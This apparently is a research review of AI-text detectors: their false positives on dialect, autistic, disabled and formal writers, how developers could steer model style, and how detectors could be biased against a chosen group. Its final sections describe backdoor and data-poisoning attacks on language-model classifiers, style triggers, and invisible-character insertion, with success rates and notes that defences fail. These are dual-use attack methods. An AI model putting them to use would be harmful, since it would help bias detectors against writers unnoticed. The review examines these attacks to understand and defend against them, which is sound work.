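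Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion, that detectors penalise formal prose rather than non-standard English. With thresholds set to catch 90% of AI text, the false positive rate was near zero on CORAAL, a collection of transcribed African American speech, and on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because transcribed speech is very different from tweets and the thresholds differed. Neither settles how detectors treat dialect in longer writing.

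Political leaning made little difference in BAID. Desklib and E5-small flagged left-leaning articles two points more often than right-leaning ones, and ZipPy one point more often. With more than 12,000 articles on each side, a two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than RADAR's 22-point gap on Reddit. Desklib and E5-small flagged neutral articles most often, which a bias against one camp would not explain.

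RADAR flagged about 1% of the news articles, whatever their politics, but about 35% of the school essays and roughly three quarters of the blog posts. Because its false positive rate depends so heavily on the kind of text, it could easily flag one forum more than another if people write different kinds of comments there. That seems a more likely explanation for its Reddit result than sensitivity to political opinion, although nobody has tested it.

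### Neurodivergent writers

There is little evidence that detectors flag autistic writers, or neurodivergent writers more generally, unusually often, though many people believe they do. The usual explanation is that these writers' prose is regular and predictable. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, for example, quotes an interviewee who says that many autistic students are being targeted because they have learned to write in a straightforward way.

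The most direct test is Chambers and Kelley (2026), *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. They compared posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums where people also write long personal stories or ask for advice. They used one post per user, removed general-forum posts that mentioned autism, and tried to remove posts by relatives of autistic people. They ran all 59,947 posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output.

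The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. It flagged shorter posts more often, and posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, so the researchers repeated the test on the first 300 words of 33,216 longer posts. The rates were then 1.7% for the autism forums and 1.2% for the others. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, sentence length and other features, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

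Predictability doesn't explain the gap. Posts from the autism forums had roughly the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher, and their sentence lengths varied about as much. Chambers and Kelley point out that clinical descriptions of autistic language mention both stock phrases, which would lower perplexity, and unusual word choices, which would raise it.

The study tested only one detector, which is now seven years old, and the researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic. They suspect the true gap is larger, because any autistic writers in the general group, or non-autistic writers in the autistic group, would hide part of it. That is plausible, but differences in topic between the forums could also have created or exaggerated the gap. Some posts were also recent enough to contain AI text. The result is a good reason to test current detectors, but it can't be used to estimate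 how often they flag autistic people.

Two other sets of results cover disabled students as a whole, a much broader category. In BAID, Desklib wrongly flagged 19% of essays by students with disabilities and 16% of those by other students, while ZipPy wrongly flagged 74% and 85% respectively. RADAR's rates were almost equal for the two groups. E5-small's rate was higher for students with disabilities in one of the paper's tables and lower in another.

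In November 2026, GPTZero reported that its latest detector had flagged none of 1,172 essays by US students with formal disability plans. With that sample, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. The essays were the held-out part of a public collection, so GPTZero may have trained on similar essays from the rest. The plans also cover many conditions besides autism and ADHD.

The individual cases are real, but they can't show that a group is flagged more often. GradPilot's *AI Detectors Flag Autistic and ADHD Writers*, a company blog post, describes two autistic students. Moira Olmsted received a zero after a detector flagged her assignment. Orion Newby's professor at Adelphi University relied on a Turnitin score of 100%, but two other detectors classified the same essay as human-written, and a New York court annulled the university's finding in January 2026. A University of Michigan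 student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder is also suing over discipline for alleged AI use. According to GradPilot, she says her instructor treated her formal, consistent style as evidence, so the problem may be human judgement rather than a detector.

Even a detector with no bias would produce cases like these. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a test in which GPTZero and Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of 500 college application essays from the summer of 2022. At a rate of 1%, an unbiased detector would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 essays by autistic students. Vendors may not be able to check for bias either. According to a copy of the Bloomberg article in the AI Incident Database, Turnitin doesn't train specifically on neurodivergent students' writing and has no medical histories to identify it by.

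### Is there a consistent pattern?

None of the results on dialect, minority communities, politics or neurodivergence is enough to show that detectors in general are biased against a group. That would require most detectors to flag the group's texts more often, even after researchers set each detector to the same overall false positive rate and matched the texts for length and topic. The gap would also have to reappear in texts from another source.

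Free detectors may disagree too much to consistently flag the same groups more often. When Stowe and colleagues ran 16 of them on the same student essays, only 5.5% of pairs of detectors had scores with a correlation above 0.6, and the strongest correlations were mainly between variants of the same detector. One detector may therefore regularly flag a writer whom another does not.

School essays come closest to showing a consistent demographic pattern, and it doesn't simply follow disadvantage. Most of the detectors in Stowe and colleagues' study gave higher scores to essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and lower scores to those by Black students. In BAID, all four detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander students more often than White students, and White students more often than Black students (18%, 14% and 13% for Desklib). But the two studies share many essays, so BAID doesn't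 independently confirm the pattern, and an E5-based detector in Stowe and colleagues' study showed the reverse. GPTZero reports no false positives for any racial group among 10,402 essays it tested.

Accusations may follow a different pattern from detector scores. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. If detectors don't flag Black students more often, teachers' suspicions or their choices about whose work to check could explain the difference. Stowe and colleagues found no significant bias when three experts judged essays by eye, but three people are too few to rule out bias, and their accuracy was no better than guessing.

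Smirnov argues that detectors consistently penalise formal, predictable prose, whoever writes it. One public detector, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, flagged 56% of formal essays by native speakers. Four of the six public detectors in one comparison flagged formal writing more often than informal writing of the same length. The results for BAID's blog posts partly fit this explanation if older bloggers write more formally. Desklib flagged 8% of posts by teenagers and 20% of posts by people in their forties, and E5-small flagged 45% and 72% respectively. The results for GenZ slang don't fit, because the same two detectors flagged it more often than the formal version.

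Smirnov also concludes that a detector can't stop over-flagging formal prose without becoming worse at recognising text from new models. This conclusion seems too strong for the best commercial detectors, which rarely flag professional writing and still catch most AI text. In Smirnov's tests, the only remedy that worked was training on formal writing labelled as human. Pangram's engineers do something similar when they search for human texts that their classifier mislabels.

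## Whose writing does model output resemble, and could a developer change that?

Model output most clearly resembles formal, edited prose. There is weaker evidence that it is also closer to some social groups' writing than to others', such as closer to Americans' writing than to Indians'. A developer can change a model's style through instructions, further training or adjustments to the model's internal activity, and in principle that could change which people a detector wrongly flags. But this would be an unreliable way to target one group, and anyone who wanted to do so would probably have easier ways.

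### Resemblance to social groups

The main evidence on politics and gender comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They gathered texts by writers whose age, gender, party or personality they knew, and trained classifiers to predict those traits from the wording. They then had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite the texts, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. Most of the rewrites stayed very close to the originals in meaning. The team then ran the same classifiers on them.

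After rewriting, the classifiers' mistakes leaned in particular directions, whereas simply blurring people's styles would have caused more mistakes in every direction. The classifiers labelled more authors as Democrats, even when they were Republicans (d = 1.35). They also labelled more authors as older (d = 1.09) and as men (d = 0.37). The statistic d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation, and by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The shift in party was therefore large and the shift in gender small. The directions were similar for all three models.

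It is unclear how far the party result applies to ordinary people, because the writers were probably politicians. The party and gender results rest on 710 texts, the same number as in a collection from the US Congress that the study used. The classifiers were also not very accurate, even on the original texts. They scored 0.66 for party on those and 0.59 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.49 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Sourati and colleagues seem to have calculated d across repeated runs of the classifiers. If so, a d of 1.35 means that the shift was very consistent, not that most Republicans were mislabelled. All three models are also several generations old.

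A classifier with two labels has to return one of them, even for a text that resembles neither party's writing. Some evidence suggests that model-edited text is like this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised in response to a human expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the revisions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other.

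The students' own revisions changed their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed them much more, in roughly the same direction whichever model did the editing, and made them unlike any of the students' essays. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. They often removed colloquial phrases and anecdotes, and they roughly doubled the amount of emotional language.

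Part of this shift is in what the essays argue, because embeddings capture meaning more than style. In another experiment by the same team, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model increased the number of essays that took no side by nearly 70%. The 86 student essays, all on one subject, cover only a small part of human writing, so the empty region may be where professional writers' essays would fall.

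The two studies are compatible. A model's style can lie outside the range of most human writing and still be closer to one group's writing than to another's, which is enough for detectors to falsely flag the first group more often.

Models can also influence people's style as they type. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans each write four short pieces in English. Some participants saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore. Indian participants who saw the suggestions wrote more like Americans than those who didn't, and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider might.

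The suggestions tended to reflect Western culture. Pizza and sushi were common suggestions for a favourite food, and Christmas for a favourite festival. Suggestions made up about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. The tasks were about culture, so it is hard to separate a Western style from Western subject matter. The model adapted when a participant's own words made the Indian context clear.

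Measured false positive rates don't follow this broad kind of resemblance. If they did, detectors would flag Americans more often than foreigners, and Democrats more often than Republicans. Instead, early detectors flagged Chinese students' English far more often than American schoolchildren's, and detectors differ in which party's supporters they flag more often. Evidently, detectors don't always rely on the features that reveal a writer's country or party.

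### Where the style comes from

The evidence on formality is more consistent. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2024) compared human text with what models wrote when given extracts from different kinds of writing, including academic articles and television scripts. Models trained to follow instructions wrote dense, noun-heavy prose, even when prompted to match informal speech. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. An example is "confirming the result" in "The team repeated the test, confirming the result".

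This style develops in two stages. A developer first produces a base model by training it to predict text from a very large collection. The base model can continue a text in many styles, but the most common styles in the collection influence it most. In post-training, the developer then uses example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to turn it into an assistant. Sourati and colleagues suggest that both stages narrow the style, because prediction favours dominant patterns and a limited set of raters decides what counts as a good answer.

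*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models to measure how much post-training contributes. Both continued the same openings of human texts, including news articles, college essays and short stories, and the researchers kept only continuations about as long as the human one. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

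The post-trained versions also shared fewer long runs of words with web text from before 2023 than the base versions did, in all five kinds of writing studied, so the result doesn't depend on detectors alone. Anand and colleagues also made most of the post-trained models less detectable by removing a single pattern from their internal activity, which suggests much of the style has a common source.

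The gap in flag rates doesn't mean that base models write just like people. Companies train their detectors mostly on output from assistants, because that is what people use, so the detectors have had little training in recognising base models. The study also used open models much smaller than today's leading systems. Still, the result strongly suggests that much of what current detectors recognise is the style models acquire when they are trained as assistants, and a developer has a lot of control over that style.

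Joe Stech, who edits a science fiction anthology, offers an explanation for bland model prose in a guest post for Pangram, *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026). An unusual piece of writing might get 5 out of 5 from one rater and 2 from another, while a bland one gets 4 from both. The bland one has the higher average (4 against 3.5), so training on the ratings rewards blandness. Stech expects this to keep models detectable for a long time, even when users ask for another style, though he hasn't tested the idea. His conclusion also depends on the scores he chose. An unusual text rated 5 and 4 would have a higher average than the bland one, so disagreement between raters makes a model bland only if they also prefer bland prose on average.

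If raters determine a model's style, its output could reflect the writing habits of the group they belong to. For example, raters who learned a formal variety of English at school might reward it without noticing. This remains a guess, because none of these studies compared the raters' own writing with the model's.

Some habits of model writing are less familiar than em dashes and words such as "delve". *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that, compared with paraphrases of the same material, leading models overuse several grammatical constructions, including verbs made from nouns (such as "to architect") and inanimate subjects (as in "the data challenges this view"). The models also overused rare sequences of words. The differences were smaller in student essays.

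These habits vary between models. The linguist Karolina Rudnicka explains in The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) that AI writing has no single style. In *Seeing in Pangram Space* (2026), Masrour, Thai and Emi examined the internal activity of Pangram's detector while it processed texts from six families of models. From that activity alone, a simple classifier could identify the right family 91% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, even though nobody had trained the detector to tell the families apart. A human writer may therefore resemble one company's model and not another's.

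### How a developer could steer the style

Stylistic steering means deliberately changing a model's writing style. The simplest way is to give the model instructions in a system prompt, a text that the developer puts before every conversation and most users never see. The developer can ask for short sentences, a casual tone or fewer dashes. This takes almost no effort, and the developer can undo it at once.

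Fine-tuning changes the model's default style. The developer collects answers in the desired style, or pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and trains the model further on them. It could hire members of a particular group to write the examples or choose between answers, which would move the model towards that group's habits. It could also reward any feature that a program can count. All the large developers already do post-training, so they would have to change the examples but not add a new process.

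The third method is a style vector, which changes the model's internal activity directly. While a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. If h stands for that list at one layer, the vector v and the steered activity h′ are:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

h′ = h + α × v

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 style traits, such as a formal tone. For each trait, they had a small open model answer everyday questions under two sets of instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking the model to avoid it. They discarded answers that didn't follow the instructions, then averaged the model's activity over each set. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector. They multiplied this vector by a strength,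 α, and added it to the model's activity while the model wrote new text. The strength controls how much of the trait to add, and a negative α suppresses the trait.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, compared all three methods on a small Llama model, using eight styles that included happy, concise, poetic and French. Their version of the style vector permanently edits the model's weights, so it needs no extra step when the model writes. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was in the requested style and to rate its quality on a scale where GPT-4's own answer counted as 10.

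| Method | Answers in the requested style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 7.89 |
| Instructions | 99% | 7.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 7.71 |
| Style vector at its best strength | 95% | 7.13 |
| Style vector, then fine-tuning | 96% | 7.95 |

In Xu and Sheng's tests, style vectors produced the requested style more reliably than instructions did for mixtures such as pessimistic and poetic (95% against 75%). For single styles, plain instructions did slightly better and reduced quality less, but Xu and Sheng describe vectors as more reliable without making this distinction. The vector's strength also needed careful tuning. At 1.0, just below the best range of 1.1 to 1.4, only 45% of answers had the style and quality fell to 5.23.

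Styles like rap and French are easy to request and recognise, but a particular person's ordinary prose is much harder to reproduce. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models from around January 2026, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model saw a sample of the reviewer's writing and, in one version of the test, detailed guidance on style. Most of the models failed, and their texts clustered largely apart from the human reviews. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole phrases from the samples.

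Style vectors also have limits. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest traits to steer in both models. Rhyme, tweet style and conditional phrasing were among the ten hardest. Vectors made from question-and-answer text often lost much of their effect when the model wrote emails or summaries. When the researchers combined up to four vectors, each trait became weaker, and applying the vectors more strongly made the text less coherent.

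Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered text towards six emotions and collected more than 7,000 ratings of it from 190 people. Moderate steering left the text easy to understand and made the emotion more noticeable to readers. This effect was strong for disgust and fear but very small for surprise.

A single vector may also be too simple to capture a whole style. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) made separate vectors for aspects of a writer's style such as tone, structure and figurative language. The vectors shared a component but partly conflicted, so averaging them cancelled out some of the style. A weighted combination, with the strength adjusted for each text, imitated writers better than a single vector did. Steering too strongly could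 still make the text less fluent or distort its content.

A social group's style is probably harder to capture than one writer's, because its members differ from each other. But a developer who wanted the group's writing flagged could perhaps do it without a convincing imitation, by shifting a few features of the model's output that detectors rely on. Formality would be an obvious candidate, since it is easy to steer and several detectors already flag formal prose more often. None of these steering studies retrained a detector on the steered text and counted its false flags on human writers.

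### A worked example with two groups

A simple calculation shows how such a change could work. Suppose a detector scores texts on one feature of style, such as formality, and its operator wants to catch 90% of the model's texts. The scores of group A, group B and the model each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for group A, 1 for group B and 4 for the model.

In a bell curve, 90% of values lie above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the average. To catch 90% of the model's texts, the detector must therefore flag every text that scores above 4 − 1.28 = 2.72. That threshold is 2.72 standard deviations above A's average but only 1.72 above B's, so the detector wrongly flags 0.33% of A's texts and 4.3% of B's. The table shows what happens if the developer steers the model to a different average and the operator resets the detector to catch 90% again.

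| Model's average | Detector flags scores | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 2.72 | 0.33% | 4.3% |
| 3 | above 1.72 | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| −3 | below −1.72 | 4.3% | 0.33% |
| 6 | above 4.72 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Moving the model from 4 to 3 brings it closer to both groups, and the detector then wrongly flags almost a quarter of B's texts. Moving it to −3 puts it on the other side of both groups, so most of the false flags fall on A. Neither group changes how it writes in either case. Moving the model to 6 protects nearly everyone from false flags, so a developer could also steer a model to reduce them.

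The calculation assumes that the operator insists on catching 90% of AI text, however many human texts are wrongly flagged. Suppose instead that the two groups are the same size and the operator allows only 1% of all human texts to be wrongly flagged. The threshold is then about 3.08, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of A's texts and 1.9% of B's. Steering the model's average from 4 to 3 no longer changes these rates, but it reduces the share of AI text the detector catches from 82% to 47%. Moving the model to −3 would still shift most of the false flags to A.

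Steering the model would cause more false flags for writers only if the operator then reset the detector. If the operator kept the original threshold of 2.72, steering the model to 3 would add no false flags, and the detector would catch 61% of the model's texts instead of 90%. At −3 it would catch almost none. A detector company would soon notice the drop and retrain, but the retrained detector would not have to rely on the same feature.

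Real detectors use many features, which usually makes the effect much smaller. Suppose the detector adds a second, independent feature on which both groups average 0 and the model averages 4. By summing the two scores, it can catch 90% of the model's texts while wrongly flagging about 1 in 8,000 of B's texts and 1 in 165,000 of A's. If the developer moves the model's average on the first feature to −3, the detector can count that feature in reverse, and the two groups' rates swap. The developer can still choose which group is wrongly flagged more often, but both rates are very low. The protection is weaker if a group differs on several features. If B averaged 1 on the second feature too, the detector would wrongly flag about 1 in 650 of B's texts even before the developer changed the model's style.

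Retraining a detector on plenty of human writing from the affected group can also help directly, because the detector can learn to give less weight to features that the group shares with the model. It needs other features to rely on instead, which it usually has if it uses many features but not if it uses only one.

The example also treats human style as fixed. Sourati and colleagues found that writing complexity became less varied after ChatGPT's release in large collections of Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news. Some of that change must come from texts that models wrote or edited. If people also pick up habits from the AI text they read, their style could move towards the model's without any steering.

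### Why someone might do this, and what would stop them

None of the studies above documents a developer steering a model so that detectors flag a group's writing. The case for worrying about this therefore rests on what someone could gain by doing it.

The main attraction would be deniability. A government or a company's owner who wanted critics to have fewer readers could ban them, but bans are visible and cause protests. Wrongly flagged posts would look like technical errors by another company's detector, and the developer could truthfully say that it had only changed its own product's writing style. A company that trains models and runs a large feed, as Google and Meta do, would have more to gain, because it could influence both the style and what happens to flagged posts.

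Changing a model's style would not cost a large developer much. Subbiah and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors, and large developers regularly adjust their models' style anyway. The change could also be hard to trace, because an edit to the weights like Xu and Sheng's, unlike a system prompt, leaves no written instruction that could leak.

Users, however, would see the result. To get a group's writing flagged, a developer has to make its assistant write more like that group. For example, a developer that opposed a political party would have to sell an assistant that writes like the party's supporters. In the worked example, moving the model from 4 to −3 would change its writing from more formal than nearly everyone's to less formal than 99.9% of group A's texts. Customers would complain long before any detector company retrained. They might not notice a slight change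 in punctuation, but a detector could also compensate for that more easily.

The developer would also need other companies to cooperate without knowing it. Detector companies would have to train on the steered model's output, their products would have to rely on the chosen feature, and platforms would have to act on the scores. If the detectors relied on some other feature instead, the plan could fail or affect the wrong people, and the developer might not find out, because it can't see most of the flags.

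Competing models make precise targeting harder still. Suppose one developer moves its model to −3 while a rival's stays at 4, and a detector with one feature has to catch 90% of each. It must now flag both very low and very high scores, and it wrongly flags about 4.6% of each group. The steering has greatly increased the harm to A, but B is no better off. A small developer would have even less influence, since detector companies care most about the models that people use most. The largest developers might have more influence than their own products give them, because a deliberate change could spread to other companies' models if those companies train on their output, as Desai and colleagues' results suggest some do.

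Anyone who could carry out such a plan would probably have a simpler way to do the same harm. A platform's owner can downrank a group's posts directly, and someone with access to a detector can change it. Steering a model's writing style seems attractive mainly to a developer that has neither a platform nor access to a detector and will accept an uncertain result.

The same shift could happen without anyone planning it. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to make their assistants sound less like machines and more like the people who use them. In the worked example, this is the move from 4 to 3, which raised the false positive rate for both groups, especially B. An update that made a popular assistant chattier could lead detectors to flag more people who write that way, and the developer would have no particular reason to check.

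## Could a detector be made to flag a chosen group?

The company behind a detector could almost certainly make it flag a chosen group's writing, and other people might be able to. Researchers have made similar text classifiers misjudge texts about a chosen group or in a chosen style, often with little loss of overall accuracy, but none of those experiments used an AI-text detector. There seems to be no public report of anyone tampering with a detector in use, but this is only weakly reassuring because a careful attempt would be hard to notice.

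What someone could do depends on what they have access to:

| Who | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The detector company | Training texts, their labels and the default threshold | Outside tests that sort errors by group |
| A platform that uses the detector | Its own threshold, and whose posts it scans | Staff who know about the rule |
| An outsider who supplies training data | A small share of the training texts | The company has to collect those texts and keep them |
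| Anyone who handles a writer's text | The text itself, before the scan | They have to reach each text, and cleaning can undo some changes |

### The company and the platform

A company decides which human writing its detector learns from. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper about detecting AI text that someone has disguised, lists the sources of one detector's training data, including reviews, news, email, student essays and writing by people learning English. *DAMAGE* also made learners' essays a large part of its test data, because earlier work had found bias against non-native speakers. A company that wanted to disadvantage learners could leave their essays out of both the training and test data. It would be hard to prove that the omission was deliberate, since every company has to leave out most human writing.

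Mislabelling a group's texts would be cruder but probably more effective. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues tested this in *Fragile Giants* (2024) on classifiers that label internet comments as toxic or harmless. In their strongest attack, they reversed the labels of two-thirds of one subgroup's training comments. For harmless comments that mention Buddhists, accuracy then fell by an average of 48 percentage points across four models. The smallest model was barely affected, while one of the larger ones lost 82 points. Larger models are better at memorising how a small group of examples differs from the rest, which here means memorising the false labels. The attack mostly failed on the smallest subgroups, where accuracy fell by about 4 points. A company's own staff could reverse that many labels, though few outsiders could.

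A platform can flag one group more often without changing the detector, by setting a lower threshold for one language, region or forum, or by scanning only some people's posts. In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering the threshold from 2.72 to 1.72 for group A alone would raise that group's false positive rate from 0.33% to 4.3%. An outside test of the detector would find nothing wrong, because the detector is the same. The platform could also defend a lower threshold for a forum by pointing, for example, to more spam there.

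### Corrupting the training data

An outsider would have to influence the detector through the texts that a company collects to train it, which is called data poisoning. One form, a backdoor, uses altered training examples to link a trigger, such as a phrase, to a chosen verdict. The classifier treats texts without the trigger normally.

In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) planted a bias in classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. They added a phrase praising a male actor to some of the training reviews and labelled those reviews negative. To measure the effect, they added the same phrase to positive reviews and counted how many the classifiers judged negative.

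Three of the five classifiers in the main results made the planted mistake every time on reviews from the film site IMDb when 3% of the training data was altered. They included BERT and RoBERTa, small language models that developers often adapt for classification. On a second collection, of single sentences from reviews, BERT and RoBERTa made the mistake every time with only 1% altered, but an older kind of network never learned it, even at 15%. Altering 10% of the data lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.7 points on IMDb and by less than 2 points on the second collection.

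"Every time" may mean only 33 reviews, because nearly all the published success rates are multiples of one thirty-third. If so, the true rate could be closer to 90%. The bias also weakened in the two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, when a paraphrasing tool reworded the IMDb reviews. The models then made the planted mistake in only 5% to 16% of cases, with the same 3% or more of the data altered.

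A normal accuracy test would miss a bias like this because almost none of its texts contain the trigger. Even without a trigger, errors on a small group's texts can go unnoticed in an average, especially if the detector already makes many mistakes. Suppose a test has 10,000 human texts, 10 of them by members of the targeted group, and the detector flags all 10. If it also flags 1% of everyone else's texts, the total rises from about 100 to 110, which nobody would find odd. For a detector that normally flags 1 in 10,000, the total would rise from about 1 to 11, which a careful tester should notice. The best detectors would therefore be harder to bias without anyone noticing, provided the test includes the group's writing.

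Poisoning can work without a trigger. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, assumed an attacker who can add training examples but can't see the model or change the texts it later classifies. They sorted film reviews into clusters of similar texts and added two mislabelled reviews for each genuine one in a chosen cluster. A BERT classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 30 points on the five worst-affected clusters, and by 51 on the worst. On all other reviews, it fell by at most 1 point. The classifier misclassified ordinary reviews that nobody had altered, just as a detector that had learned to flag a group's natural style would misclassify that group's ordinary writing.

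But those clusters grouped inputs that the model represented similarly, and they need not match any social group. In the same researchers' tests on census records and photographs of faces, such clusters were usually easier to attack than groups defined by race and by age, gender or education.

### Bias against minority groups

Without a trigger, a planted bias shows up when someone compares error rates by group. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) tried to avoid this by making a classifier treat a group differently only when a trigger was present. One test aimed to have tweets about women classified as negative. With the trigger present, three models classified 78% to 84% of the tweets about women as negative, compared with 24% to 27% of those about men. Without the trigger, the accuracy gap between the two groups grew by less than 1 percentage point.

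Software that scans models for backdoors also did badly. Two scanners found 6 and 9 of 50 models with this kind of backdoor, compared with at least 45 of 50 models with simpler ones. When Xue and colleagues adapted one scanner to search group by group, it judged 14 of 20 models correctly, but it needs a list of the groups to check.

An attack on abusive-language classifiers had much less consistent results. In *Beyond Detection*, Liang, Payani and colleagues (2023; not the team behind the TOEFL study) trained classifiers on harmless comments about a minority group that they had labelled abusive. With BERT, the gap in how often the classifier called comments about Black and White people abusive rose only from 1.5 to 2.0 points, and accuracy fell from 74% to 65%, which any tester would notice. The effect was largest on a classifier designed to treat groups equally, whose gap rose from 1 point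 to 11 while its accuracy fell by only 2 points. Training a classifier to be fair evidently doesn't protect it from deliberately corrupted training data.

In all these studies, the groups are the people a text is about. A classifier can recognise them from a few words, such as "Buddhist" or "she". For soft censorship by style, a classifier would have to recognise which group the writer belongs to, which is usually much harder.

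### Style as the trigger

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) gives the closest evidence on style. You and Lowd used a single trait of style as the trigger, such as informal language with internet slang, old-fashioned diction or a conversational tone. They had a language model rewrite training texts to show the trait and kept the labels correct, so a person checking the data would find no false labels. In a set of film reviews, the rewritten texts were all positive, and the classifier learned to treat the trait as a sign of a positive review.

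When the rewritten reviews made up 5% of the training data, the classifier labelled 97% of negative reviews with slang as positive. The rate was over 99% for old-fashioned diction and 83% for a conversational tone. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within 2 percentage points of normal in all three collections. Seven students who looked for suspicious texts missed 45% of those with old-fashioned diction, 64% of those with slang and 76% of those with a conversational tone.

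The best of three automated defences against the slang trigger reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 39%, while the other two reduced it to 71% and 83%. Four more defences mostly failed to reduce the success of this kind of attack.

Nobody seems to have repeated this with an AI-text detector, but that would not be a large step. Many free detectors are adapted from the same small language models, and the method would again work even if every training text were correctly labelled. If the AI half of a detector's training data contained many texts in one group's style and the human half contained few, the detector could learn to treat that style as a sign of AI. This could also happen by accident. In both cases, the remedy is to add more human writing in that style to the training data.

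But the attack might be weaker against real people's writing. A language model also wrote the test reviews, and it was told to show the trait, so the trait was probably stronger and more uniform than slang in a person's own writing. A detector's training data usually contains plenty of informal human writing, which would counteract the false association.

Outsiders would have trouble getting their texts into a good detector's training data. The human texts in *DAMAGE* come from collections made before 2022, so nobody can add new ones. Pangram itself generates the AI counterparts to its hard human texts, so outsiders have little chance to supply those either. A small developer who downloads a ready-made collection is more exposed, because attackers could target the public datasets on sharing sites, as Xue and colleagues point out. A company that retrains on its users' reports would give outsiders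 another way to add texts.

### Changing a text before the scan

Detectors such as Binoculars have no labelled training examples to corrupt, but any person or software that handles a text before the scan could still change it. For example, an editor or a publishing tool could do so without the writer knowing.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine open detectors on two collections of English texts. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, then made changes that a reader can't see, such as inserting characters that take up no space on the screen. The table shows the share of human texts that four of the detectors flagged after this insertion.

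| Detector | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 98% | 100% |
| Average rank of each word among the model's predictions | 81% | 100% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 31% |
| LastDE | 10% | 68% |

The other five detectors flagged at most 2% in the first collection, and the two trained classifiers among them flagged almost none. A likely reason for the difference is that a language model soon predicts the repeated invisible characters easily, so it rates the whole text as more predictable. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts with a small model and 99.9% with the larger pair of models that its developers recommend.

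Researchers could easily have missed this problem in earlier tests because they usually altered only the AI texts. In such a test, adding invisible characters raised the chance that the word-probability detector scored a random AI text above a random human one from 75% to nearly 100%. When Shill and Nandi altered the human texts too, the chance was 58%, not much better than guessing.

This attack is easy to defend against. Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones and put the remaining characters into a standard form. The word-probability detector's false positive rate then fell from 98.5% to 1%, and the cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts that had contained invisible characters.

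The cleaning needs some care. With a much longer list of look-alike letters, four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts than before, while the researchers' own list of 47 caused no such increase. Both collections of texts were in English. Replacing Greek and Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would garble a text in Greek or Russian, so a platform that cleaned every post this way could create a new problem for people who write in those languages.

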